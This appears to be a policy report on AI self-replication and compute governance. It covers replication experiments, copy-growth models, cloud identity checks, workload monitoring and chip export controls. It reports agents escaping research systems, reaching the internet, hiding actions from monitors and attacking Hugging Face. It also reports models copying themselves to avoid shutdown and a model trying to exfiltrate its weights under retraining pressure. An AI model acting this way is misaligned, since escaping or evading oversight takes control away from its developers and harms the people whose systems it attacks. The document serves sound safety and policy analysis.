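A pause of this kind stops an attack from the developer's own machines however many agents are involved, and it needs no cooperation from chip sellers or cloud companies. But it also stops the developer's legitimate research, so the company has a reason to keep it short. The September incident came less than two months after OpenAI shut down the model behind the July attack, which suggests removing one model did not solve the wider problem.

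OpenAI used the September pause to let teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. They found previously unknown flaws, reached the internet, and again found ways to communicate across the boundaries meant to separate them. OpenAI fixed the flaws and barred internet access before it resumed training. In a statement quoted by Asianet Newsable, OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors.

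On October 22, the outside reviewers METR and Redwood reported several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from that monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The findings came from a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. By then OpenAI had also informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorized activity connected with its agents.

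## Models that copy themselves to other machines

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on computers that OpenAI controlled, so OpenAI could stop them by ending its tests. A model that copied itself to other machines would be harder to stop, because no single company could switch off every copy, and closing an account would not affect a copy running on somebody else's hardware.

To make a working copy of itself, an AI system has to get access to a machine with enough memory, move the model's parameters there along with the software that lets the model act as an agent, and start both so that the copy can work on its own.

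### Copying to a machine the system may use

The easiest version of the test gives the system a machine to copy itself to. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, ran this version on 32 models, nearly all from 2024. They told each agent to copy itself and gave it login details for the target, which was a separate environment on the same physical server with one 80-gigabyte chip. A trial succeeded if the copied model and its agent software both ran there and answered a message.

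Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once in ten trials. The two best, with 32 billion and 123 billion parameters, succeeded in seven. A model with about 14 billion parameters, small enough for a good personal computer, succeeded in three. (Pan and colleagues also give a rate of 10 percent for a model of that size, possibly a different one.)

The 123-billion-parameter model would take up 246 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, three times what the chip could hold. A file name in one of the trial records indicates that the model ran in compressed form. At half a byte per parameter, it needs about 62 gigabytes, which the chip could hold.

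These trials show that models could already install working copies of themselves in 2024, at least on a machine that researchers had prepared. The models did not have to find the machine, or break into it or pay for it.

### The skills tested one at a time

RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute published in April 2025, covers more of the process but tests each part separately. Its 20 tasks include buying computing from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives results for 11 of them. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60 percent.

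The best models did well at obtaining money and computing but struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep their access. The tasks simplify what a system would have to do in reality, and the UK AI Security Institute thought the models it tested were unlikely to succeed outside the laboratory.

A model can also score well on separate tasks but have a low chance of completing the whole sequence. If a model succeeds at each of four stages 60 percent of the time, and the stages are independent, it completes all four only 13 percent of the time (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13).

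In earlier RepliBench tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, but a task counted as a success if any of ten attempts worked. If the attempts are independent, a model could fail 14 of every 15 and still score about 50 percent. That success rate may be enough for breaking into servers, where a system can try many targets, but it is less useful for renting machines, because a provider may block a customer after a few failed checks.

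### Breaking in and copying in one sequence

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, told agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable test server and set up a working model there (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). The open-weight models copied themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI do not give their models access to their own parameters, so Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had to install a copy of an open-weight model instead.

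| Agent | Model it copied | Chips used to run that model | Success, refusals excluded | Success, refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | One A100 | 33% (16 of 48) | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | Two H100s | 19% (9 of 47) | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Two H100s | 81% (29 of 36) | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Two H100s | 33% (12 of 36) | 15% |

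The rates that exclude refusals better indicate what a determined person could do with an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads one can train it not to refuse. The 27-billion-parameter model did better than the larger one, but it belongs to a newer generation, and the samples are so small that the difference could be due to chance. The 95 percent intervals overlap, at about 22 to 47 percent for the smaller model and 10 to 33 percent for the larger.

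Breaking in was often easier than installing a working copy, because the servers had weak security. Claude Opus 4.5 gained full control of the server in all 37 runs that it did not refuse, but produced a working copy in only six. Opus 4.6, released three months later, usually completed the installation as well. Installation was also the stage where agents had the most difficulty in RepliBench, but the best model had largely overcome that difficulty by February 2026.

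The 81 percent is the rate at which Opus 4.6 installed a Qwen model, not a copy of itself. If Anthropic had closed the account running Opus, only Qwen models would have remained to attack the next server.

Air and colleagues also let Qwen3.6-27B copy itself along a chain of four machines that they had rented in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave one instruction to the agent on the first machine. It copied itself to the second machine, that copy copied itself to the third, and the copy on the third did the same to the fourth. The three transfers took 2 hours 41 minutes, about 54 minutes each, and the experimenters then stopped the last copy.

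If each step had a 33 percent chance of success, three steps in a row would succeed about once in 27 tries. Air and colleagues describe one such chain and give no success rate, so their example shows that a chain is possible but not how often one would work. The machines came from three cloud companies, which illustrates how a chain could get around the limits of any one provider. If the machines had belonged to strangers, someone would have had to persuade companies or owners in four countries to act.

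### How fast copies could multiply

Palisade also built a simulator that applies its measured rates to an unlimited supply of weak servers. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, a simulated run with Opus 4.6 produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours. Palisade calls this an upper limit, not a realistic forecast.

A simple formula shows how much depends on the success rate. Suppose every copy attacks one new server in each period of length τ and succeeds with probability s. After a time t, the expected number of copies is

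N = (1 + s)^(t/τ).

With a success rate s of 81 percent and an attempt every 45 minutes, the number of copies N is about 13,000 after twelve hours, which matches the simulator. With Qwen3.6-27B's success rate of 33 percent and the 50 minutes per copy that The Decoder reports, N is about 60. In one version of Palisade's test, the agent that installed the copy also had to start it on the next attack, and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in only 6 percent of runs. At that rate, with 50 minutes per attempt, there would be two copies after twelve hours.

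The figure of 13,000 therefore seems to be based on the assumption that every copy can attack as well as Opus 4.6, although the copies in the experiment were Qwen models. A single Opus agent could keep installing Qwen copies, but Anthropic could stop that agent.

Removing copies also slows the growth. If defenders eliminate a fraction d of the copies in each period, the number stops growing when d reaches s/(1 + s), where s is the success rate. This is 25 percent for a success rate of 33 percent, and 45 percent for one of 81 percent. Defenders would have to work fast, because a period here lasts less than an hour. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate from Mandiant that organisations took a median of ten days to detect a break-in.

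### The supply of suitable servers

The formula assumes that the copies never run out of targets, but Air and colleagues think that finding targets would probably be the main bottleneck. A target must be reachable from the internet, have a weakness the model can exploit, and contain a chip with enough memory. Few exposed servers have such chips. In the experiments, the agents received the target's address, so they never had to search for one.

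Nobody has published a count of suitable servers. Suppose, for illustration, that a model could break into 100,000 servers and that one in 500 of them had a suitable chip. The model could then copy itself to at most 200 of them, however good it was at hacking. The number might be lower still, because owners buy these expensive chips to use them. A chip running its owner's work may not have enough free memory for a copy of the model, and the owner would probably notice if that work stopped.

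The test servers also lacked the firewalls and intrusion detection that companies normally use, and each contained login details that would rarely be so easy to find on a real server. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared such environments to "soft jelly" in remarks to The Guardian quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He expects the models to do much worse on a company network with even moderate monitoring.

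O'Reilly also thinks the size of the models would expose the copying, because the intruder would have to send about 100 gigabytes through the network for every new machine. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B takes up 119 gigabytes, which needs 16 minutes on a connection of one gigabit per second. Air and colleagues reply that transfers of this size are routine where people work with AI. That is a reasonable point, since those places are also the most likely to have suitable chips. The transfer would be easier to notice on an ordinary office network, but such a network would rarely have a chip that could run the model.

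### Models that fit one chip and models that need a cluster

The supply of targets shrinks quickly as models get larger. A model with P parameters stored at b bytes each needs at least

n = P·b / M

chips, rounded up, where M is the memory of one chip. The next table applies this to chips with 80 gigabytes. It leaves out the additional memory that a model needs for its record of the text so far, so the real numbers are somewhat higher.

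| Parameters | Chips at one byte each | Chips at half a byte each |
|---|---|---|
| 27 billion | 1 | 1 |
| 122 billion | 2 | 1 |
| 1 trillion | 13 | 7 |
| 5 trillion | 63 | 32 |

A 27-billion-parameter model can run on any server with one such chip. A trillion-parameter model such as Kimi K2.6 would need most of an eight-chip server even when heavily compressed. Some of the strongest closed models may have more than 5 trillion parameters (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). A model of that size would have to control at least four eight-chip servers at once, with fast connections between them.

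Moving the model also takes longer. At one byte per parameter, a model with 5 trillion parameters is 5,000 gigabytes, which would take 11 hours to send at one gigabit per second.

A system could rent the hardware instead of breaking into it. At the prices Air and colleagues give, one A100 costs $1 to $2 an hour, or $720 to $1,440 for a 30-day month. Thirty-two H100s would cost roughly $58,000 to $92,000 a month. The system would have to earn or steal this money and get past the cloud company's identity checks, unless it used a stolen account. A system that rented from a single company would still be under a provider's control, because the company could end the rental.

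The models that could do the most harm are therefore the hardest to copy. But small models are improving, so next year a server with one chip will be able to run a model that is better at attacks than any it can run now.

### Copies on household devices

Anthropic has tested whether a model could run without AI chips. Nolan reports that its researchers split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android television boxes. Each box cost about $55 and had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold the model. Together, the boxes cost $825 and had 60 gigabytes of memory, and they ran the model slowly.

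If each copy of a model could run across several hijacked household devices, the supply of suitable servers would no longer limit the spread of copies, because millions of household devices are poorly secured. At 15 devices per copy, a million hijacked devices could hold about 67,000 copies. Each copy would run slowly, however, and would depend on its devices staying switched on and connected.

Anthropic tested spreading in a separate experiment, on eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. Only GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, completed every step, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models could do only individual steps. Anthropic has shown that a small model can run on cheap devices and that a larger one can spread through a simulated network, but it has not shown a single model doing both.

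Based on the past progress of small models, Anthropic expects one to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. It also found that small models did better when earlier copies left notes for later ones. Their success at the setup task rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later generations. Even so, Anthropic expects a self-copying program to spread slowly, with the number of infected devices doubling every few days. If the number doubled every three days, it would grow from one device to 13,000 in about 41 days.

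Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, objects that the experiment was designed to succeed. Anthropic's test software started the programs, the programs had instructions to spread, and the target machines required no password. These objections make the result weaker evidence about real devices, though many household devices are also badly protected. They matter less for the television boxes, where the only question was whether the hardware could run the model.

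### Ability and inclination

In all these experiments, the researchers told the models to copy themselves. The results measure ability, and a model that can copy itself may never try to unless told to. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had no evidence of models attempting this spontaneously, even though their measured ability had risen from 5 to 60 percent. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* likewise states that no model in the Institute's tests showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour.

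The Institute's report covers models released up to October 2025, so its findings may not apply to later ones. OpenAI's agents took over some of Hugging Face's machines in July 2026 but are not known to have copied their model there. This is some evidence that the agents were not strongly inclined to replicate, but their model may have been too large for those machines, and they already had all the computing they needed from OpenAI.

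Other experiments show that a model may start making copies when they would help it achieve a different goal. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, told models to keep an online service available while an automated process kept shutting parts of it down. The instructions did not mention copying. Claude Sonnet 4 launched at least one additional copy of the service in every trial and went beyond three copies in 90 percent of them. DeepSeek-R1 launched at least one in 20 percent of trials and never went beyond three. The smallest Llama model launched none.

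These differences suggest that models' inclination to copy themselves depends heavily on the model as well as the task. But launching more copies is an ordinary way to keep a service available, and the models worked within a group of servers they had permission to manage. Liu and colleagues' results are better evidence that models use too many resources than that they try to escape.

In a more worrying case, Pan and colleagues told an agent to study an update that would shut it down, and to keep the system running during the upgrade. The agent copied itself to another server without being told to. They describe only one successful trial, and the instruction to keep the system running gave the agent a reason to make the copy.

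Greenblatt and others found a stronger effect in a 2024 experiment, which Air and colleagues cite. After training on documents that stated Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, Claude 3 Opus tried to copy its parameters to an outside machine in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in a control condition. The researchers had created both the threat of retraining and the opportunity to copy, so these rates do not predict what a model would do in ordinary use.

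A human attacker could tell an open-weight model to spread, even if the model had no inclination to do so. Any reluctance the model had to copy itself would protect nobody if the attacker had trained it away. OpenAI and Anthropic put less weight on replication in their rules than they once did. Air and colleagues note that OpenAI's safety framework no longer makes releases depend on it, and that Anthropic has removed it from the abilities that trigger one of its sets of safeguards.

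### Whether the spread could be reversed

Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, believes that people will soon be unable to shut down a rogue AI because it could copy itself to thousands of computers around the world. Air and colleagues make the same argument. Each copy in their main experiments held the full model and could run without the machine it came from, so defenders would have to find and disable every copy. Fixing one weakness might not be enough either, because the agent in the four-machine chain exploited a different one on each server.

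The counterargument is that rogue copies would have far less computing power than lawful operators. Even if the simulator's 13,000 copies each had a whole H100, together they would have 0.08 percent of the computing power that Epoch AI estimated was in operation at the end of 2025. Lawful operators could run many more agents, and stronger ones, to find copies and repair vulnerable servers.

Both claims can be true. The defenders' extra computing power helps them find copies, but a cloud company cannot switch off someone else's server or television box, and a few surviving copies could start spreading again. The number of copies might therefore stay small but never reach zero.

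How much harm a small number of copies could do depends on the model. A few hundred hijacked servers could probably run as many agents as took part in the attack on Hugging Face, but models that fit on one chip are probably much less capable than the research model that most of those agents used. Copies of such a model would be more of a lasting nuisance than a rival to anyone with a data centre, but they would become more dangerous as small models improved.

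## Identity checks and monitoring by cloud providers

An attacker who has no AI chips can rent them from a cloud provider. A model that was copying itself could do the same if it had the money. The provider can ask who the customer is, measure how much computing they use, and switch the machines off. Since 2023 researchers have proposed laws that would require some of these measures, and in 2024 the US government drafted a rule. Most of the proposals target companies that train powerful models. Such training takes thousands of times more computing than the attacks described so far.

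### Why compute looks easy to control

Sastry and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that compute has four properties that suit it to regulation. It is detectable, because training or running AI on a large scale often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power. It is excludable, meaning that sellers can withhold it from particular buyers, because chips are physical objects. Data, algorithms and finished models are much harder to withhold. Compute is also quantifiable, meaning that it is easy to measure and report. Finally, a few firms dominate key steps in making the chips. A government that controls compute can therefore see who is building advanced AI and influence what they build.

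These properties hold best for large clusters. The 40 chips that ran 100 agents in Wang and colleagues' experiment would fit in five servers and draw roughly 50 kilowatts, while a data centre for a large training run needs around 10 megawatts. A provider can still turn away a small customer, but the customer can try many others, because many firms rent out advanced chips even though few make them. A provider can also count a small customer's chip-hours as exactly as a large one's, but it cannot tell from the count what the chips were used for.

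*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud providers act as intermediaries between governments and AI companies, much as banks help enforce laws against money laundering. Providers would protect their customers' models and data from theft, record how much computing each customer used, verify customers' identities and some of their claims about their work, and cut off those who broke the rules.

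Heim and colleagues consider keeping records and closing accounts highly feasible, since providers already do both. Providers cannot yet switch off one particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. A provider could therefore close an account it knew a self-copying model was using, but could not easily search its other machines for more copies.

### Identifying customers above a threshold

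Egan and Heim describe the identity check in more detail in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. A provider would count each customer's chip-hours, which it already records for billing, and convert them into a total number of operations. It would set warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold would have to identify the company, its directors and the people who ultimately own it, and explain in general terms what the computing was for. If the customer sublet the machines, the provider would look into the subtenants where relevant. The provider would also report customers who matched a high-risk profile set by the government.

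The check would also establish that the customer is a real person or company. Egan and Heim say that an AI system might try to acquire computing for itself, perhaps to copy itself, and they want providers to make sure no such system becomes a customer.

They expect most customers to use far less computing than the threshold and a few AI developers to use far more. This makes the threshold easy to apply to developers, but an attacker who only runs a model falls in the same group as nearly all other customers.

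A worked example shows how far below the threshold he would be. The number of operations a customer can perform is roughly

O = n · p · u · t,

where n is the number of chips, p is the peak speed of one chip, u is the share of that speed the customer achieves, and t is the time in seconds. An H100 has a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training. The threshold here is 10²⁶ operations, the figure in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Heim and colleagues estimate that reaching it takes about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 percent of peak speed. The table uses the same 34 percent for every customer.

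| Customer | Chips | Time | Operations | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer training a large model | 60,000 | 90 days | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 160% |
| Group as large as the one that attacked Hugging Face | 280 | 7 days | 5.8 × 10²² | 0.06% |
| Team of 100 agents | 40 | 12 hours | 5.9 × 10²⁰ | 0.0006% |

(The first row comes out above the threshold because Heim and colleagues' estimate is on the high side. By this formula, about 38,000 chips would be enough.)

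The threshold covers the developer by a wide margin but doesn't cover either group of agents. If the team of 100 ran its 40 chips continuously for a year, it would use less than half a percent of the threshold amount. The 2023 order also required owners to report clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, but 40 chips have only 1/2,500 of that capacity.

As with fraud campaigns, a threshold low enough to flag the team would flag mostly legitimate customers. The roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 could run 400,000 jobs of 40 chips at once.

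### The rule the US proposed in 2024

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (January 29, 2024) sets no minimum size for identity checks. A US provider would have to verify every foreign customer before opening an account, even for a free trial. The rule covers services on which customers can run software of their choosing, so it applies to rented machines but probably not to accounts that only give access to a company's model.

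The provider would collect the customer's name, address, e-mail address, telephone number and source of payment, and the internet addresses used to manage the account. It would collect the same details for anyone who owned at least 25 percent of a corporate customer or had substantial control over it. Its procedures would have to specify when to refuse, restrict or close an account if it could not establish who the customer was. It would keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

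American customers are exempt once the provider has established that they and their owners are American. This gives a different result from Egan and Heim's scheme for several kinds of customer:

| Customer | Egan and Heim's scheme | Proposed US rule |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign company training a very large model | Identity check | Identity check and a report on the training |
| US company training a very large model | Identity check | Exempt |
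| Foreign attacker renting 40 chips | Below the threshold | Identity check |
| US attacker renting 40 chips | Below the threshold | Exempt |

The duty to report training comes from the 2023 order, which, Heim and colleagues explain, required providers to tell the Department of Commerce when a foreign person used their services to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The proposed rule leaves the exact technical conditions to later notices. It defines the models of concern by their possible use in cyberattacks, including deceptive messages, the search for software flaws, and disinformation. Because the duty applies only to training, a foreigner who rents machines to run an existing model for one of these purposes would have to identify himself, but the provider would not have to report anything about the model.

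The rule would also let the government impose "special measures" requiring providers to restrict or end service to particular foreign customers, or to a whole country, with a record of using US cloud services for cyberattacks. The government invited comments until April 29 on topics including how it should decide when to use these measures, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

The rule exempts Americans because it relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president control dealings with foreign persons after declaring a national emergency. Heim and colleagues point out that the government would have to maintain a permanent state of emergency, which critics could call an overreach. Congress would probably have to pass a new law to cover Americans as well.

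The rule carries out two executive orders, one from 2021 on cyberattacks and one from 2023 on AI. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the government has since revoked the 2023 order. This weakens the basis for the training reports, but the identity checks also rest on the 2021 order. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, still listed the rule as proposed in March 2025. A June 2026 paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI discussed identity checks by cloud providers as something others had proposed, which suggests that they were not yet a general requirement in the US.

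The comparable European thresholds apply to model developers, not cloud customers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The UK's code of practice is less prescriptive and not legally binding. Ansari finds that the Act, the code and the revoked US order do not address inference. In 2024, Heim and colleagues listed China among the countries trying to impose new reporting duties on AI companies and compute providers, but such duties do not necessarily require providers to verify each customer.

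### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues examined the privacy policies of large and small cloud providers and interviewed six of the providers between October 2023 and February 2024. They found that providers know a lot about how a customer uses the hardware but very little about what the customer runs on it.

| Type of information | Examples | Does the provider normally have it? |
|---|---|---|
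| Customer | Name, billing address, payment card, internet address | Yes |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes |
| Cluster | Power use, traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance |
| Individual server | How busy the chips and their memory are | At some providers |
| Workload | Code, data and settings | No |

Providers also measure how much data enters and leaves their data centres, and some charge for it. A provider can therefore tell that a customer kept 40 chips busy overnight and sent out a few gigabytes, but normally not whether those gigabytes were letters to customers or deceptive e-mails. Its contracts allow it to look at a customer's data only in limited cases, such as under a court order, and some providers sell "confidential computing" services designed to prevent even the provider from seeing the data.

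Measurements of the hardware can reveal what kind of work it is doing. A large training run uses thousands of chips at a steady rate, with heavy traffic between servers and little outside traffic. Heim and colleagues report that classifiers trained on a public set of over 3,000 jobs from a university computing centre recognised AI workloads with 95 percent accuracy. They caution that the researchers ran most of the jobs themselves on a small range of hardware, and that a 5 percent error rate may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

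Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 to measure the electricity the chip drew. From five-second samples, they could distinguish training, inference and work unrelated to AI with 97 percent accuracy, even for models their classifier had not been trained on. The method does not depend on software that the customer could tamper with, but someone has to install the probe on the machine, and Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one chip.

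Even a perfect classifier would be little help against an attacker who only runs a model, because it would label the attacker's work as inference, just as it would a customer-service chatbot or a programming assistant. To tell them apart, the provider would need to know what the customer wants the output for.

A future form of confidential computing might let customers prove facts about their work, such as which model they ran or which safety test it passed, without revealing the rest. That would help a regulator check a developer's claims. It would be much harder to prove that a model's output had a lawful purpose, because the purpose is not part of the code.

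### Monitoring content and monitoring patterns

*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a cloud provider might look for dangerous uses. The provider could monitor content, meaning customers' prompts and the model's answers, or it could monitor patterns of computing for unusual amounts or kinds of use.

Monitoring content is practical when the cloud company runs the model itself. An automated filter could scan the traffic and keep a record only when it found strong signs of a particular misuse, such as work on a pathogen. Companies that run models already keep some logs to detect abuse. Ansari reports that OpenAI keeps them for 30 days by default but lets approved customers opt out, and that Google's standard period is 90 days.

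If the customer rents bare hardware and runs an open-weight model on it, the provider has no such logs. Goemans and colleagues think that monitoring content would then require advances in confidential computing, and they doubt that even these advances would make monitoring legal or commercially viable on the necessary scale. Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company rents out computers and would have to bear some of the cost. But Heim and colleagues, who argue for giving providers more duties, also consider direct access to customers' code and data unacceptable.

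Cloud providers can monitor patterns of computing use without reading customers' content. Goemans and colleagues suggest that this could work for tasks that are open to misuse and benefit greatly from extra inference, such as searching software for flaws. They are uncertain whether such tasks use enough computing to stand out, and whether they will still stand out as ordinary customers use more.

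The amount of computing used in known attacks suggests that most would not stand out to a provider. An attempt at AISI's simulated corporate network uses up to 100 million tokens. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's hardware could process about 190,000 times as many in a day in 2025. A hacking agent's use of computing also looks much like a programming agent's, since both work for hours, run commands, and reread a long record of what they have done. An attacker with one hard target may do best with a single agent, which takes up less than half a chip on average, so he would look like one of the provider's smallest customers.

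An attack on thousands of targets at once is easier for a cloud provider to notice than an attack on one. Running 1,000 agents at once would take roughly 250 to 400 chips. At the H100 rental prices given in the previous section, 400 chips would cost about $1,000 to $1,600 an hour. A new customer who suddenly ordered that many might well have to speak to a salesperson, because Egan and Heim note that very large orders usually involve negotiation. Attackers could, however, rent fewer chips at once by spreading the work over a longer time.

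Comparing an account's current activity with its history can help reveal stolen access. But attackers who open their own accounts have no such history, so the provider can only compare them with other customers, whom they resemble.

Goemans and colleagues think the methods would work best together. If a filter flagged possible misuse and the account's use of computing jumped at the same time, the provider could justify inspecting a few specific records, unless the account belonged to a verified customer with a legitimate reason for such work. A security company that tests its clients' networks would otherwise trigger both signals every day. This combination requires content to filter, so it would help mainly with models that the provider runs itself.

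Ansari's survey of 20 ways to govern inference similarly finds that major providers already sell the basic technology for 15 of them, including identifying account holders, counting tokens and limiting how fast a customer can use a model. This technology may not work against a determined opponent, and Ansari rates none of the 20 as adequate against a state that runs the model itself. The ratings are one person's judgment, although a second rater checked seven of them and agreed exactly on five. They also apply to models served by commercial providers, whereas someone who runs an open-weight model on rented machines controls the software that would count tokens and limit speed.

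### Models that improve after training

Training thresholds rest on the assumption that a model's abilities depend mainly on the computing and data used to train it. Goemans and colleagues argue that this is becoming less true. Users can improve a finished model by letting it use more computing on each task, giving it better tools, combining several agents, or giving it special data or equipment that its developer never had.

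A Qwen model with only 4 billion parameters matched OpenAI's much stronger o3-mini by using a technique that combines many attempts. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's Gemini 3, a generally better model, on several well-known tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Outsiders can also extend a model in ways its developer did not plan. In 2025, a group sponsored by the Chinese state built its own attack system around Anthropic's Claude Code.

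Ansari suggests that doing more work at inference might let a model reach an ability with 10²⁴ training operations instead of 10²⁶. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but if they are roughly right, such a model would be well below both the US and EU thresholds. The extra inference would appear on somebody's bill, but the bill need not be large. An $85 attempt at AISI's network would cost about $210 if it used 2.5 times as many tokens.

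Critics reply that the underlying model still limits what users can get out of it, and Goemans and colleagues concede that most of the striking demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. The browser experiment by Wang and colleagues supports the critics, since extra copies of a small model could not make up for its weakness. Goemans and colleagues answer that such improvements still let more people do something dangerous, even if the best models remain the most capable. Both sides can accept training thresholds as a first filter for finding the developers of the best models.

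### Privacy, cost and providers outside the scheme

Critics have called identity checks by cloud providers incompatible with privacy rules, as Goemans and colleagues note. Heim and colleagues reply that their proposal affects only a few large companies, that European data protection law mainly protects individuals, and that providers already hold most of the information. These arguments are strong for a threshold of 10²⁶ operations but weak for one of 40 chips, which would affect small firms, university groups and some individuals. Monitoring every request to a model intrudes more than identity checks do, because requests can contain details of people's private lives.

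One objection to identity checks is their cost. Banks have applied similar checks for decades, and Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $274 billion worldwide on preventing financial crime in 2022, including $41 billion in the US. Egan and Heim expect their scheme to cost far less, because only a handful of rich providers would have to check a handful of customers. This argument doesn't apply to the proposed US rule, which covers every foreign customer. Heim and colleagues report that critics have said such broad checks are ineffective against cyberattacks and make US providers less competitive.

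Some providers might also ignore the rules. US regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Egan and Heim conclude that regulators should be willing to impose substantial penalties on cloud providers from the start, and suggest rewarding employees who report violations.

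Identity checks are less likely to stop an attacker who needs 40 chips than a developer planning a large training run, because the attacker needs only one small provider in a country without such checks. Egan and Heim point out that few data centres are big enough for large training runs and that US companies own most of them. Dividing a run among several providers would not help the developer much either. Heim and colleagues estimate that a next-generation model would need more than ten providers to stay below a threshold set just above current models, and few providers have that much capacity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), an earlier paper by Ansari, adds that a provider's records cover only its own customers and miss anyone who owns the hardware.

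Egan and Heim propose an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and lists countries that fail to meet them. Countries could also make access to advanced chips depend on joining, which would make the scheme a form of export control. But governments have less reason to agree on this than on money laundering. Some may want to attract business with lighter rules, and many will not trust foreign providers with their companies' secrets. Heim and colleagues note that Chinese law requires companies to help the intelligence services, and that the US ordered Microsoft to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts in 2022.

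Resellers separate the provider from the person who uses the machines. The proposed rule would make US providers ensure that their foreign resellers run their own identity checks and keep the same records. This would work for lawful resellers, which could lose their contracts, but not for criminal services that resell stolen access, because the provider does not know they exist.

A cloud provider may itself be the developer it is supposed to check. Heim and colleagues warn that such a company has a strong incentive to report falsely, and they recommend outside inspections and whistleblower protections. An identity check would be pointless in that case, as it would have been for the agents that attacked Hugging Face from OpenAI's own research systems.

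### Records for investigators

Identity checks may be more useful after a small attack than before it. One stated purpose of the proposed US rule is to make it easier for law enforcement to request records. If investigators traced an attack to a rented machine, the provider could tell them who had paid for it and which internet addresses the customer had used to manage it. This would work even if the attack had not used an unusual amount of computing, because evidence from the victim would lead investigators to the account.

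Identity records could deter a person who lives where the police can reach him. They would matter less to a group that works for a government or lives under one that refuses to cooperate. If the attacker used a stolen account, the name on file would be the victim's, although the addresses might still help identify the attacker. Because the rule exempts Americans, a US provider would not have to keep these records for an attacker it had verified as American, although its ordinary billing records might identify him.

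## Export controls on chips and on remote use of them

A government can also restrict who may buy chips, which limits what cloud providers can rent out. The United States does this with export controls. A company needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, before it sends advanced AI chips to certain countries or to companies based in them. The controls also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

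The government adopted these controls mainly to slow China's military and AI industry, not to stop hackers or fraudsters. The controls limit an attack only if they apply to the attacker and he needs more chips than he can get another way. For years, the easiest alternative was to rent the chips abroad.

### Why renting fell outside the rules

BIS first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. According to *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, BIS initially underestimated how much a developer could do with large numbers of weaker chips and relied too heavily on limiting the speed at which chips exchange data, a figure manufacturers could understate or make adjustable after the sale. In October 2023 BIS replaced that limit with one on performance density, roughly the computing power per unit of chip area. BIS also extended the licence requirement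 to 43 countries to stop chips reaching China through intermediaries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

Renting was harder to restrict because the chip stays in the data centre and no goods cross a border. The customer sends in data and gets results back. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised companies that "providing computational capacity" was not subject to its regulations. Cloud companies had relied on this understanding for nearly twenty years.

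Chinese companies used remote access early. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* reports that iFlytek, a Chinese AI company, rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties. Later, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes this largely to data centres that served customers in China, and says smugglers probably took some of the chips into China. Import figures alone don't show how many chips served customers remotely and how many were smuggled.

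### The AI Diffusion Rule and its suspension

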